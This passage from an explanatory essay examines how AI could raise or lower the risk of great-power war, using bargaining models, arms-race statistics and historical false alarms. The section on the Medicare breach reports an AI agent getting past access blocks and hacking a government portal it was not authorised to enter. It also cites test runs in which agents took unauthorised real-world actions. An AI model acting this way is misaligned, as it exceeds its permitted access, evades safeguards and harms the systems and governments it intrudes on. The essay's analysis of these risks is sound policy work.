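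Some defenders of Perimeter have made a serious argument that a dead hand makes war less likely. Leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait when they receive a doubtful warning, instead of launching before their missiles are destroyed. Perimeter also needed signs of actual explosions, so a false radar alarm, like those both superpowers had during the Cold War, would not have been enough to set it off.

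An AI-based successor might be less cautious. If software could combine satellite images, intercepted messages and radar tracks, a government might be tempted to let it act on signs of a coming attack, without waiting for explosions. The software would then have to judge intentions from ambiguous evidence, and an enemy could try to deceive it. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), the political scientist James Johnson argues that even AI that only supports decisions would be destabilising if it replaced human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. Rendall and colleagues allow that a machine might decide more rationally than a person, but worry that it could miss things people grasp without effort.

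### The Medicare breach

Automated defences and launch systems use powers that people deliberately gave them. An *AI agent*, a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps with tools such as a web browser, may also do things that nobody authorised.

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent look up public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

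An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal that had refused it access, although nobody had told it to break into anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the agent "found a way around those blocks". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), which reports his remarks, describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

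The harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics on health care use, with no patients' medical histories or bank details. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and said the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal.

The delay is more worrying for the question of war. After reviewing billions of agent runs, OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and OpenAI did not tell the country until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent, three months after the breach. OpenAI said it had spent the time between August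 and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The Australian government announced the breach while President Xi was visiting Washington, and several commentators asked what would have happened if the victim had been China. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that the breach had for the first time raised the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI said in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* that if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse, each government would need a way to convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought that the less the two countries trusted each other, the greater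 the danger would be.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese missile-warning network during a standoff over Taiwan, and Chinese technicians trace it to the United States the same day. Beijing asks Washington whether it ordered the intrusion. US officials check with the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and truthfully answer that it did not. They can't explain what happened, because the company doesn't yet know. If Chinese investigators then prove that the agent was American, the denial will look like a lie to Beijing.

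The eventual explanation would also be hard to believe, since governments are developing agents to attack adversaries' networks. The US Army wants agents that can do this with minimal human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

Intrusions are very common, however, and governments rarely treat them as acts of war. States have spied on one another's computers for decades. In July 2026 attackers using AI agents compromised Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel files, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). Suspicion fell on a group linked to China, but when Taiwan confirmed the intrusion in mid-August, it did not name a culprit. Uncertainty about who is responsible can therefore hold a government back. The dangerous case is one in which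 the victim is confident about which country the intrusion came from but wrong about whether that country's government ordered it.

An intrusion would also have to threaten something much more important than health statistics, such as a warning network. Spying on such a network can look the same as preparing to disable it, because both begin with breaking in and exploring the system. A government that already feared a first strike might respond before it knew which was happening.

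It is hard to say how often agents exceed their instructions in ways that matter. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute found no resulting harm. It had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access to see what the agents could do, so the rate of about 8% is not the failure rate of ordinary products. In October, US security agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task or its oversight without anyone directing it to.

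### The risk during a crisis

The earlier estimate of one accidental war in 200 years used calm-time chances of 5% for misreading a serious incident and 5% for failing to contain it. If a standoff raises both to 30%, and there are still 20 incidents a year of which a tenth are serious, the expected number of serious failures a year is:

20 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18

That amounts to 1.8 in ten years, or 36 times the calm rate. The earlier estimate counted each such failure as a major war.

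Few standoffs would stay that tense for ten years, so a monthly figure is more useful. The chance of such a failure is about 1.5% in a crisis month, compared with 0.04% in a calm one. If one month in twelve is a crisis, the average is about 0.02 failures a year, or one in roughly 50 years, and crisis months account for three-quarters of that risk. Averaging the two chances over the whole year before multiplying them would give only 0.01, about half the correct figure.

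Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, build a similar chain to study how smaller wars could draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of such wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. They warn that treating pathways as independent makes the total too low when the pathways reinforce one another. It can also make the total too high if a single cause, such as the spread of AI, drives several pathways and the analyst counts it more than once.

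The 30% figures are invented, like the 5% ones, and leaders might do better than they assume. Senior leaders pay closer attention during a crisis, and a careful government could pull its drones back or require a human order for every shot. If this cut serious incidents from a tenth of the total to a hundredth, the crisis rate would fall to 0.018 a year. But the players in RAND's game treated autonomy as a way to show resolve, and a real government might do the same.

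### What a direct trigger needs

A machine is most likely to start a major war directly when five conditions coincide:

- Tension between the two countries is already high, so that each side is looking for signs of an attack. In a quiet year the same incident might lead to a protest and an inquiry.
- The system can kill people or reach something of strategic importance, such as a warning network. The greatest danger is near nuclear weapons. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions, because swarms remain uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. They think AI in or around nuclear forces has much more potential to do so.
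- Leaders have little time to decide. Kempkey and colleagues think Cold War proxy conflicts stayed below the level of great-power war partly because leaders had hours to decide, and they expect AI to shorten that time.
- The victim can't tell an accident from an order, even if it knows which country the system came from.
- The two governments have no channel that both trust and answer. When a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, a senior US official complained that nobody in China picked up the phone, as Fedasiuk recalled in Foreign Policy.

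A machine with authority to launch nuclear weapons could set off a war without meeting some of these conditions, since a trusted channel is of little use once missiles are in the air. A conventional clash or a cyber intrusion would probably have to meet nearly all of them. The Medicare breach happened without military tension, threatened nothing of strategic value and left Australia plenty of time to respond. An agent inside a rival's missile-warning network during a standoff could meet all five conditions.

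## The case that AI raises the risk of war indirectly

Leaders could also start a major war even if every machine works as its designers intended. A president who has watched AI perform well in exercises may expect to win, and one who thinks a rival is pulling ahead may be afraid to wait. The case for this danger depends mainly on how leaders behaved with earlier technologies and whether AI differs from those technologies in important ways.

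### Expecting a quick victory

According to Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, wars often begin when an aggressor expects a quick and fairly easy victory, often because of a new technology it thinks it has mastered before its enemy. In 1914 Germany had excellent railways and a plan to beat France quickly and then turn on Russia. In 1941, after his quick victory over France, Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. American leaders expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 they hoped precision weapons would make the war in Iraq easy. The first phase in Iraq went quickly, but the war lasted years.

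Brookings thinks AI may be especially likely to encourage a first strike because it can speed up attacks, including those on command systems. Leaders might believe they could disable an enemy's leadership before it had time to respond. In the AI Frontiers essay, Singer adds that the early stages of an arms race are the most dangerous, because nobody yet understands the new weapons. Railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the defender in the First World War, and the armies ended up in trenches, but before 1914 many people thought they favoured the attacker. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI favours whoever strikes first.

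All these examples are wars that happened, so they don't show how often a new technology leads to war. To estimate that, we would also need cases in which a state gained a powerful new weapon and stayed at peace. For example, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Technology also wasn't always the main source of confidence. Brookings suggests that Putin expected an easy war in Ukraine in 2022 perhaps because Russia had taken Crimea so easily in 2014. Even in Germany, not everyone was optimistic. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff in 1914, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long.

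A leader who expects AI to deliver a quick victory could start a war that is more likely to be long than short. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that commercial AI relies on plentiful data and many chances to train, while wars are rare and confusing. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose.

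### When the two sides disagree about who would win

In the earlier bargaining example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning, war cost each side 0.1, and both preferred any split that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose A now believes that AI has raised its chance to 0.85, while B still puts it at 0.6:

- A will accept no less than 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75.
- B will give up no more than 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

No settlement remains. If B's estimate is the right one, A is about to choose a war worth 0.5 to it over an offer of up to 0.7. If A's is right, B is about to lose more by fighting than it would have lost by conceding a little extra. In general, the range closes when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than the combined costs of war:

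*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Here the difference is 0.25 and the combined costs are 0.2. A difference of 0.15 would have left some room for a deal.

Nuclear weapons change this calculation a lot. If war would do each side damage worth twice the value of what is in dispute, the combined damage is four times that value. Disagreement about who would win can offset at most one times that value, because two estimates of a probability can't differ by more than 1. It therefore can't eliminate the range of settlements that two nuclear powers prefer to war when both expect retaliation.

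War could still break out if B misread A's willingness to fight. Suppose A came to believe that its AI could find and destroy nearly all of B's nuclear weapons. A would then estimate its losses at 0.1 again and demand 0.75. B would give up the whole territory rather than fight, so both sides would still prefer some settlements to war. But B, confident that its weapons would survive, might assume that A also feared retaliation, treat the demand as a bluff and refuse it.

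Political scientists disagree about whether rational governments would ever fight because of *mutual optimism*, in which each side expects to do well in a war. In 2007 Fey and Ramsay proved that, in a general class of models, they would not. The intuition is that a rival's willingness to fight is evidence about how the war would go. If A seems ready for war, B should suspect that A knows something and revise its estimate, and A should do the same when B refuses to back down. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, replied that the proof needs two implausible assumptions, and that if either is relaxed, sufficient optimism can cause war.

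With AI, governments may also learn less from a rival's confidence than the proof implies. B could easily conclude that A's generals were confident only because they had believed a contractor's sales pitch.

### Why AI is hard to count

Before 1914, rival powers could count each other's battleships. Singer notes that Britain launched 29 capital ships from 1908 to 1912 and Germany launched 17. Nuclear powers can also estimate one another's warheads reasonably well. AI is harder to measure because much of what matters is in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't inspect, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps explains in her chapter of a collection written with colleagues.

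Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, gives several reasons why that isn't enough to judge its AI capabilities. A country may control a data centre in another country. Chips can do many jobs, and it is hard to check which ones they are doing. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware.

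Even a full copy of a rival's software might not reveal the rival's strength, because nobody knows how test scores translate into performance in battle. Suppose two navies each have 200 identical drones, and one installs an update that doubles the number of targets its drones hit in trials. Satellite photographs would show no change, and even the navy that installed the update wouldn't know whether it would work against real jamming. In a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), Carol Kuntz warns that the US Defense Department cannot yet assume it can accurately predict the effects of its own AI.

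A government could try to prove its strength by showing its rival what the software does, but if the software finds submarines by a pattern in their movements, the rival will change the pattern. A weaker government may also prefer to leave its strength uncertain. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that can buy off rebels or risk fighting them. Once the government stops guaranteeing peace, more uncertainty about arms makes war more likely, yet the rebels gain from that uncertainty even if no war breaks out. The paper suggests that weak states in nuclear negotiations may have a similar incentive.

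The CSIS study tested whether people behave differently when they can't judge a rival's AI. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis over an ally. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, one that knew the extent of the rival's AI and one that knew only that the rival had some.

The groups mostly made similar choices, including their mix of diplomacy and pressure, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the players who didn't know the extent of its AI chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response, hoping to end the fighting by hitting harder.

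That result fits the argument about uncertainty, but it could be due to chance. The researchers reported at least six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The rival was also scripted to escalate whatever the players did, so the games can't show whether uncertainty makes a war more likely to begin.

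### Arms racing

A government that can't measure a rival's AI has a reason to build more of its own. The rival can't tell whether the build-up is defensive, so it does the same, and both may end up less secure.

Singer thinks the AI race is more intense than earlier ones because leaders fear that whoever falls behind will never catch up, so they treat second place as worthless. In earlier races, second place was still useful. Germany built only 59% as many capital ships as Britain, but its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War, and China deters the United States with about 16% as many nuclear warheads. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model better than Americans had expected, commentators immediately called it a "Sputnik moment".

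Fear of losing the AI race can do harm, even though a country that lost could probably still deter an attack, since a better language model wouldn't enable its rival to sink its submarines. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk countries will take when they bring AI into the nuclear domain. A government that thinks it is losing may put a system into service before testing it properly.

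People have long disputed whether arms races cause wars. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the British foreign secretary in 1914 blamed the arms race for making war inevitable. The 1930s seemed to support the opposite view, because war came after Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

The statistics are also less clear than either lesson. *Simple Tests for Arms Races War* (2025) revisits a 1983 study by Paul Diehl in which war followed 3 of 13 arms races (23%) and 9 of 73 cases without one (12%). The rate was almost twice as high after arms races, but there were so few of them that one fewer war would have lowered it from 23% to 15%. However, Susan Sample's 1997 work compared several definitions of an arms race across several sets of disputes and found that arms races were associated with escalation to war.

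Countries with something important to fight over are likely both to arm and to fight, so the AI race could be a result of the danger of war as well as a cause. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* describes racing as a way for states to reveal information. In principle, that could help prevent war, since heavy spending shows that a state cares about the outcome. But AI spending is a poor signal of this because companies do much of it for commercial reasons.

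### Less time for a nuclear decision

Singer warns that leaders could have less than ten minutes to make a nuclear decision, instead of 15 to 30. His warning is mainly about *boost-glide weapons*, which a rocket carries up before they glide and steer towards the target. He lists Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. He concedes that these weapons are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later.

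Time matters in a crisis. US officials raised many of their most dangerous options in the first few days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and President Kennedy had time to reject them.

It is much less clear that AI is responsible for the loss of time. Warning times were already short before today's AI. During the Cold War, a submarine near the coast could have hit some targets in about ten minutes. In January 2018 a senior US general said that the United States would have less than 15 minutes' warning before a North Korean launch, according to Government Executive (2018). The United States was already flying experimental gliding weapons in 2010 and 2011. The hard part was making them survive the heat and remain controllable. Singer mentions adaptive controls and inertial navigation, but engineers had versions of both decades ago. AI may improve both without being the reason these weapons exist.

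Countries with early-warning satellites may also lose less time than Singer suggests. A boost-glide weapon starts its flight on a rocket, and satellites can detect the rocket's heat. Cameron Tracy and David Wright modelled such flights in 2020 and found that existing satellites could probably observe the glider for most of its journey as well. A leader with good satellites would therefore get the first alert about as early as before. Confirmation from ground radar and a good idea of where the weapon is going would arrive later, and both still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether the alert is real.

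AI could shorten decisions more directly by making a government fear for its own weapons. If a rival seems able to track its mobile launchers, the government may want to fire its missiles at the first warning, however long the incoming missiles would take to arrive. A RAND study that Government Executive described in 2018 argued that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilising. A system that almost works might even be more dangerous than one that does. A government that fears this tracking could respond by building more launchers or turning to weapons that are harder to detect.

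AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a warning leaves 12 minutes and officers need 8 of them to work out what the sensors show. If software could do that work in 2 minutes, the leader would have 10 minutes instead of 4. That would help only if the analysis was right and the leader had good reason to trust it.

### Cheaper war

If machines took over enough of the fighting to cut each side's costs from 0.1 to 0.02, the range in the bargaining example would shrink to 0.58–0.62. Peace would still be possible, but a disagreement of 0.05 about A's chance of winning would be enough to prevent a deal.

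RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to study a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic costs or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would only marginally strengthen US competitors' incentive to use force. The author advises the United States to use technology to improve its chance of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, because that would make its promise to defend the third country more believable.

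The dissertation also tested whether robots would make war more popular. It presented Russians with a possible military intervention and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on their support for it. Moral arguments mattered most. The result is only modest evidence about what the Kremlin would do, because Russians may be wary of answering such questions frankly and an autocrat needs public approval less than an elected leader does.

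Earlier research found that drones increase public support for fighting because they spare soldiers' lives. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that this effect may be exaggerated. Leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict, so people who hear that their country will use drones may therefore picture a smaller, safer operation and support that operation.

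The war in Ukraine is a more direct test, and so far it counts against the idea that machines let countries fight a large war with few soldiers and few casualties. Both armies depend heavily on drones, but drones have supplemented soldiers rather than replaced them, and infantry still has to hold ground. Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it needed more men, and casualties on the two sides total many hundreds of thousands. Cheap drones have also made it very dangerous to move near the front, so attackers risk heavier losses.

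The same problem would be worse in a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because the troops would first have to cross the sea. Cheap machines are more likely to tempt leaders into small strikes, which would raise the risk of a major war only if the other side escalated.

### Unrest at home

AI could cause serious unrest if it put many people out of work within a few years, and a government facing unrest might start a *diversionary war* to unite an angry public against a foreign enemy. The usual example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, when its military rulers faced protests and a failing economy.

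Political scientists have found much less support for this idea than its popularity suggests. Jack Levy noted in a 1989 review of the research that historians often described wars as diversionary, while statistical studies had found only a weak and inconsistent link between unrest at home and conflict abroad. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2003 that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. In later work they added an exception for leaders who expected a coup or revolt to remove them by force, because these leaders had more reason to gamble on a conflict.

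China's record also counts against the theory. Taylor Fravel showed in 2005 that Chinese leaders had often made concessions in territorial disputes when they faced serious threats at home, partly because they wanted their neighbours' cooperation. Fravel later re-examined the invasion of the Falklands and doubted that diversion explained even that case.

A nuclear-armed great power would be an especially bad target for a diversionary war. When Argentina's rulers invaded the Falklands in 1982, they did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. AI could cause more upheaval than anything in the historical data, but a leader struggling to contain unrest at home has good reasons to avoid a second crisis.

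### Better information and stronger defences

Some of the same mechanisms could make war less likely. If better analysis lowered A's estimate of its own chance of winning from 0.85 to 0.72, and raised B's estimate of A's chance from 0.6 to 0.65, A would accept as little as 0.62 and B would offer up to 0.75, which would reopen the bargaining range. But if only A had the better software and kept its results secret, B would have no reason to change its estimate.

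Kreps hopes to solve this with shared simulations. She focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on common ways to test them, choose inputs and present results. A system might forecast how a blockade would affect a country's politics or how a rival would react to a naval deployment. If both sides got similar forecasts, each would be less likely to misread the other.

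The weak point is the inputs, because a government that has reason to exaggerate its strength to a rival's ambassador has the same reason to exaggerate it in the data it supplies to a shared simulation. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage, and that governments could treat a shared but mistaken forecast as neutral truth. Even so, a simulation could help by revealing consequences that neither government had noticed, since neither has a reason to lie about those.

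AI could also improve warning of an attack. War on the Rocks (2022) describes how machine learning could help drones gather intelligence over long distances and in dangerous places. A leader who can see that the opposing army is still in barracks has less reason to strike first. But a drone that can find an army can often find missile launchers too, and its owner cannot easily prove that it is only for warning. Other uses are less threatening. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies possible benefits in planning, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and strengthening human oversight.

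Stronger defences would reduce the temptation to strike first. In the earlier example of pre-emptive war, peace broke down because attacking first raised A's chance of winning by 0.25, which was more than the combined costs of 0.2. If cheap drones cut the advantage to 0.1, a peaceful split would be possible again. Missile defence is an exception, because a shield that can't stop a full nuclear attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, which could make striking first look safer.

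### Would faster progress be safer?

Kreps also argues that governments should want AGI to arrive sooner, provided they can see it coming. She thinks the greatest danger is the period beforehand, when states don't know what their rivals can do or would tolerate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes shortening this period and reducing the uncertainty by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and publishing test results.

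Brundage thinks speed adds to the danger because developers who are racing cut corners. He notes that three leading AI companies had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had once held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. He also argues that the Cold War superpowers became less likely to fight only after they had spent a long time working out ideas about deterrence, talking to each other and agreeing on ways to build confidence. If AI can change the strategic situation within weeks or months, governments may not have time to do the same.

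Invented figures can illustrate where they disagree. If a slow transition lasts 20 years with a 1% chance of war each year, the total chance is about 18%. A four-year transition with a 3% chance each year has a total chance of about 11%, so it would be safer even though each year is three times as dangerous. At 5% a year, the four-year total is also about 18%. Kreps would be right unless racing made each year about five times as dangerous or much of the danger continued after AGI arrived.

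They also started from very different timetables. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and progress so far has been much closer to his forecast. Kreps wanted a short transition, but one open enough for governments to follow one another's progress. She concedes that a state hoping to gain from a temporary lead has a strong reason to hide it. The faster AI improves, the more valuable such a lead may seem.

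## Whether accidents and false alarms have started wars

The earlier estimate of one accidental war in 200 years depended on invented odds that governments would misread a serious incident and fail to contain it. There have been many mistaken shots, false warnings and stray missiles, but no well-documented case led directly to a war between great powers. This record is good evidence that governments can contain a single mistaken shot in a calm year, but much weaker evidence that they can contain a nuclear alarm in a crisis. Sceptics take it as strong evidence that governments contain accidents.

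### Did anyone lose control?

The First World War was for decades the standard example of an accidental war, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg rejected the view that rigid mobilisation plans took over in the last days of July 1914 and dragged the great powers into a war none of them wanted. His 2000 paper, *The "Accidental War" Question*, challenged the broader idea that a crisis can escape its leaders' control. He argued that the leaders of 1914 knew what they were choosing. Before Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, its foreign minister told the tsar that war had become unavoidable, and both Russian and German leaders understood that German mobilisation would mean an attack. According to a summary on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians, Trachtenberg agrees that Germany fought a preventive war but finds that Russian and French leaders were thinking in similar terms.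 He doesn't count how many wars have been accidental, but his argument matters because 1914 was supposed to be the best example.

In *Wars Are Not Accidents*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues more broadly that there are few historical examples of conflicts that began without policymakers' authorisation. His main cases come from the Cold War. In October 1962 Soviet air defences shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval, and President Kennedy held off retaliating. In the early 1950s Soviet and American pilots fought each other over Korea, and both governments hid this from the public to avoid demands for escalation. Lin-Greenberg thinks leaders can usually avoid escalation because they can choose targets that limit casualties, warn the other side in advance or announce that their strikes are over.

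Pottinger and Turpin (2024), two former White House officials, take the strongest position. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, they argue that a mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause. They rely on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who studied nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found it hard to name one that was accidental. They also point to the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of American and Chinese military planes near Hainan in 2001. People died in both, but neither came close to causing a war.

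These claims are partly true by definition. Any war that lasts more than a few days will involve orders from the top, so a test that looks for authorisation will hardly ever find an accident. A better question is whether the war would have happened, at that time and on that scale, without the mistake. Three cases look less comfortable on that test:

- In July 1937 Japanese troops on a night exercise near Beijing heard shots and found that a soldier was missing. He soon came back, but by morning the two sides were fighting. Local commanders agreed a truce, both governments sent reinforcements anyway, and the war lasted eight years.
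- On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. The commander on the scene soon warned that bad weather and jumpy sonar operators might explain the reports. President Johnson bombed North Vietnam regardless, and within three days Congress had authorised him to use force.
- In May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff went to look and found nothing, but President Nasser still moved his army into Sinai and closed a vital strait to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June.

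In each case leaders had time to discover the error, and some already had the correct information. That supports the sceptics' view that people choose wars. But each mistake also gave leaders an occasion to fight that they might not otherwise have had, or not so soon.

### How often states strike because they expect an attack

A government that believes a false warning might start a pre-emptive war, so the number of pre-emptive wars is a rough upper limit on the number started by false warnings. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted pre-emptive wars in a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, including a war only if the attacker's main motive was fear of an imminent attack. He found three among the 67 wars between states since 1816, or about 4%: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967.

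Reiter's explanation is that striking first harms a state politically. In October 1973, for example, Israel was correctly warned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Hours before they did, Prime Minister Golda Meir turned down a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she feared losing American support if Israel appeared to have started the war.

A broader count in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) gives a much higher figure. Lindley estimated that 29% of 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. He counted cases in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His data did not record how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate the two types. If Reiter's count is roughly right, most of the 23 were preventive.

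Reiter has since taken a stronger view. In *Untied Hands* (2025), he writes that crises "almost never escalate into inadvertent wars", because states prefer to keep the freedom to back down. Fellow political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch summarises the book as finding essentially no instances of inadvertent escalation in the historical record.

Inadvertent escalation that stops short of war is less rare. Lin-Greenberg describes a recent example. When Israel bombed the Iranian embassy compound in Damascus in April 2024, Israeli officials expected a minor response, but Iran sent hundreds of drones and missiles. The two countries then stepped back, and he uses the episode to show that war is almost never inevitable. They did go to war in June 2025. That war was deliberate, which fits his thesis, but the 2024 exchange had already broken their habit of fighting through proxies, so even a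 contained incident can make the next crisis more dangerous.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within about six minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

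On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed two incoming missiles, then about 200. A computer chip worth less than a dollar had failed, putting nonzero digits in messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The alarm ended because the numbers made no sense, different command posts had different totals, and the sensors showed no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

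President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that during one of these alarms he received a night-time call reporting hundreds of missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He said he was about to wake the president when he learned in a third call that it was a mistake. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart later counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had to evaluate a possible threat. Most were routine, and frequent false alarms may have made the officers more sceptical.

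The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. It had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed any missiles. He later put his confidence at about 50-50.

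Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though popular accounts often credit him with saving the world. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone. Petrov's report still mattered because it spared them from interpreting an apparently confirmed attack in a few minutes.

In each of these false alarms, someone checked the warning against separate evidence before doing anything irreversible. In 1983, much of that evidence was Petrov's own idea of what a nuclear war would look like.

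### Shots at the wrong target

The conventional incidents went further, because the mistake had already happened before anyone could stop it.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, and said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The Stark's crew had tracked the plane but did not expect an attack, because Iraqi flights were common. A lookout saw the missiles seconds before they hit, and the automatic gun that might have shot them down was on standby. Iraq apologised and promised compensation, which it later paid. The United States accepted this response partly because it preferred Iraq to Iran. It also gave its captains more freedom to fire first.

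Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the same waters and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but sailors told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military signal. The Navy's inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The captain of a nearby frigate had concluded that the plane was no threat, but nobody stopped the Vincennes from firing.

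Many Iranian leaders thought the Americans had acted on purpose, but instead of retaliating, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. This suggests that an incident can be contained even if the victim doesn't accept that it was accidental. Iran was exhausted after eight years of war, though, and fear that the United States was about to join in probably helped persuade its leaders. A stronger country with the same suspicion might have retaliated.

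The two incidents were also connected. The Stark's captain had lost his career for failing to defend his ship, and every captain in the Gulf knew it. The lesson the Navy took from that accident made its captains more likely to fire on an aircraft that posed no threat.

On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew for several minutes and came down about 124 km inside Pakistan, hitting nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it, and Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day. India took two days to admit the launch and at first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An inquiry later found that officers had departed from procedure, and India dismissed three of them. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar strike but held back because something about the launch looked wrong. One missile with no live warhead, in a quiet month,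 was poor evidence of an attack, even without an explanation from India.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

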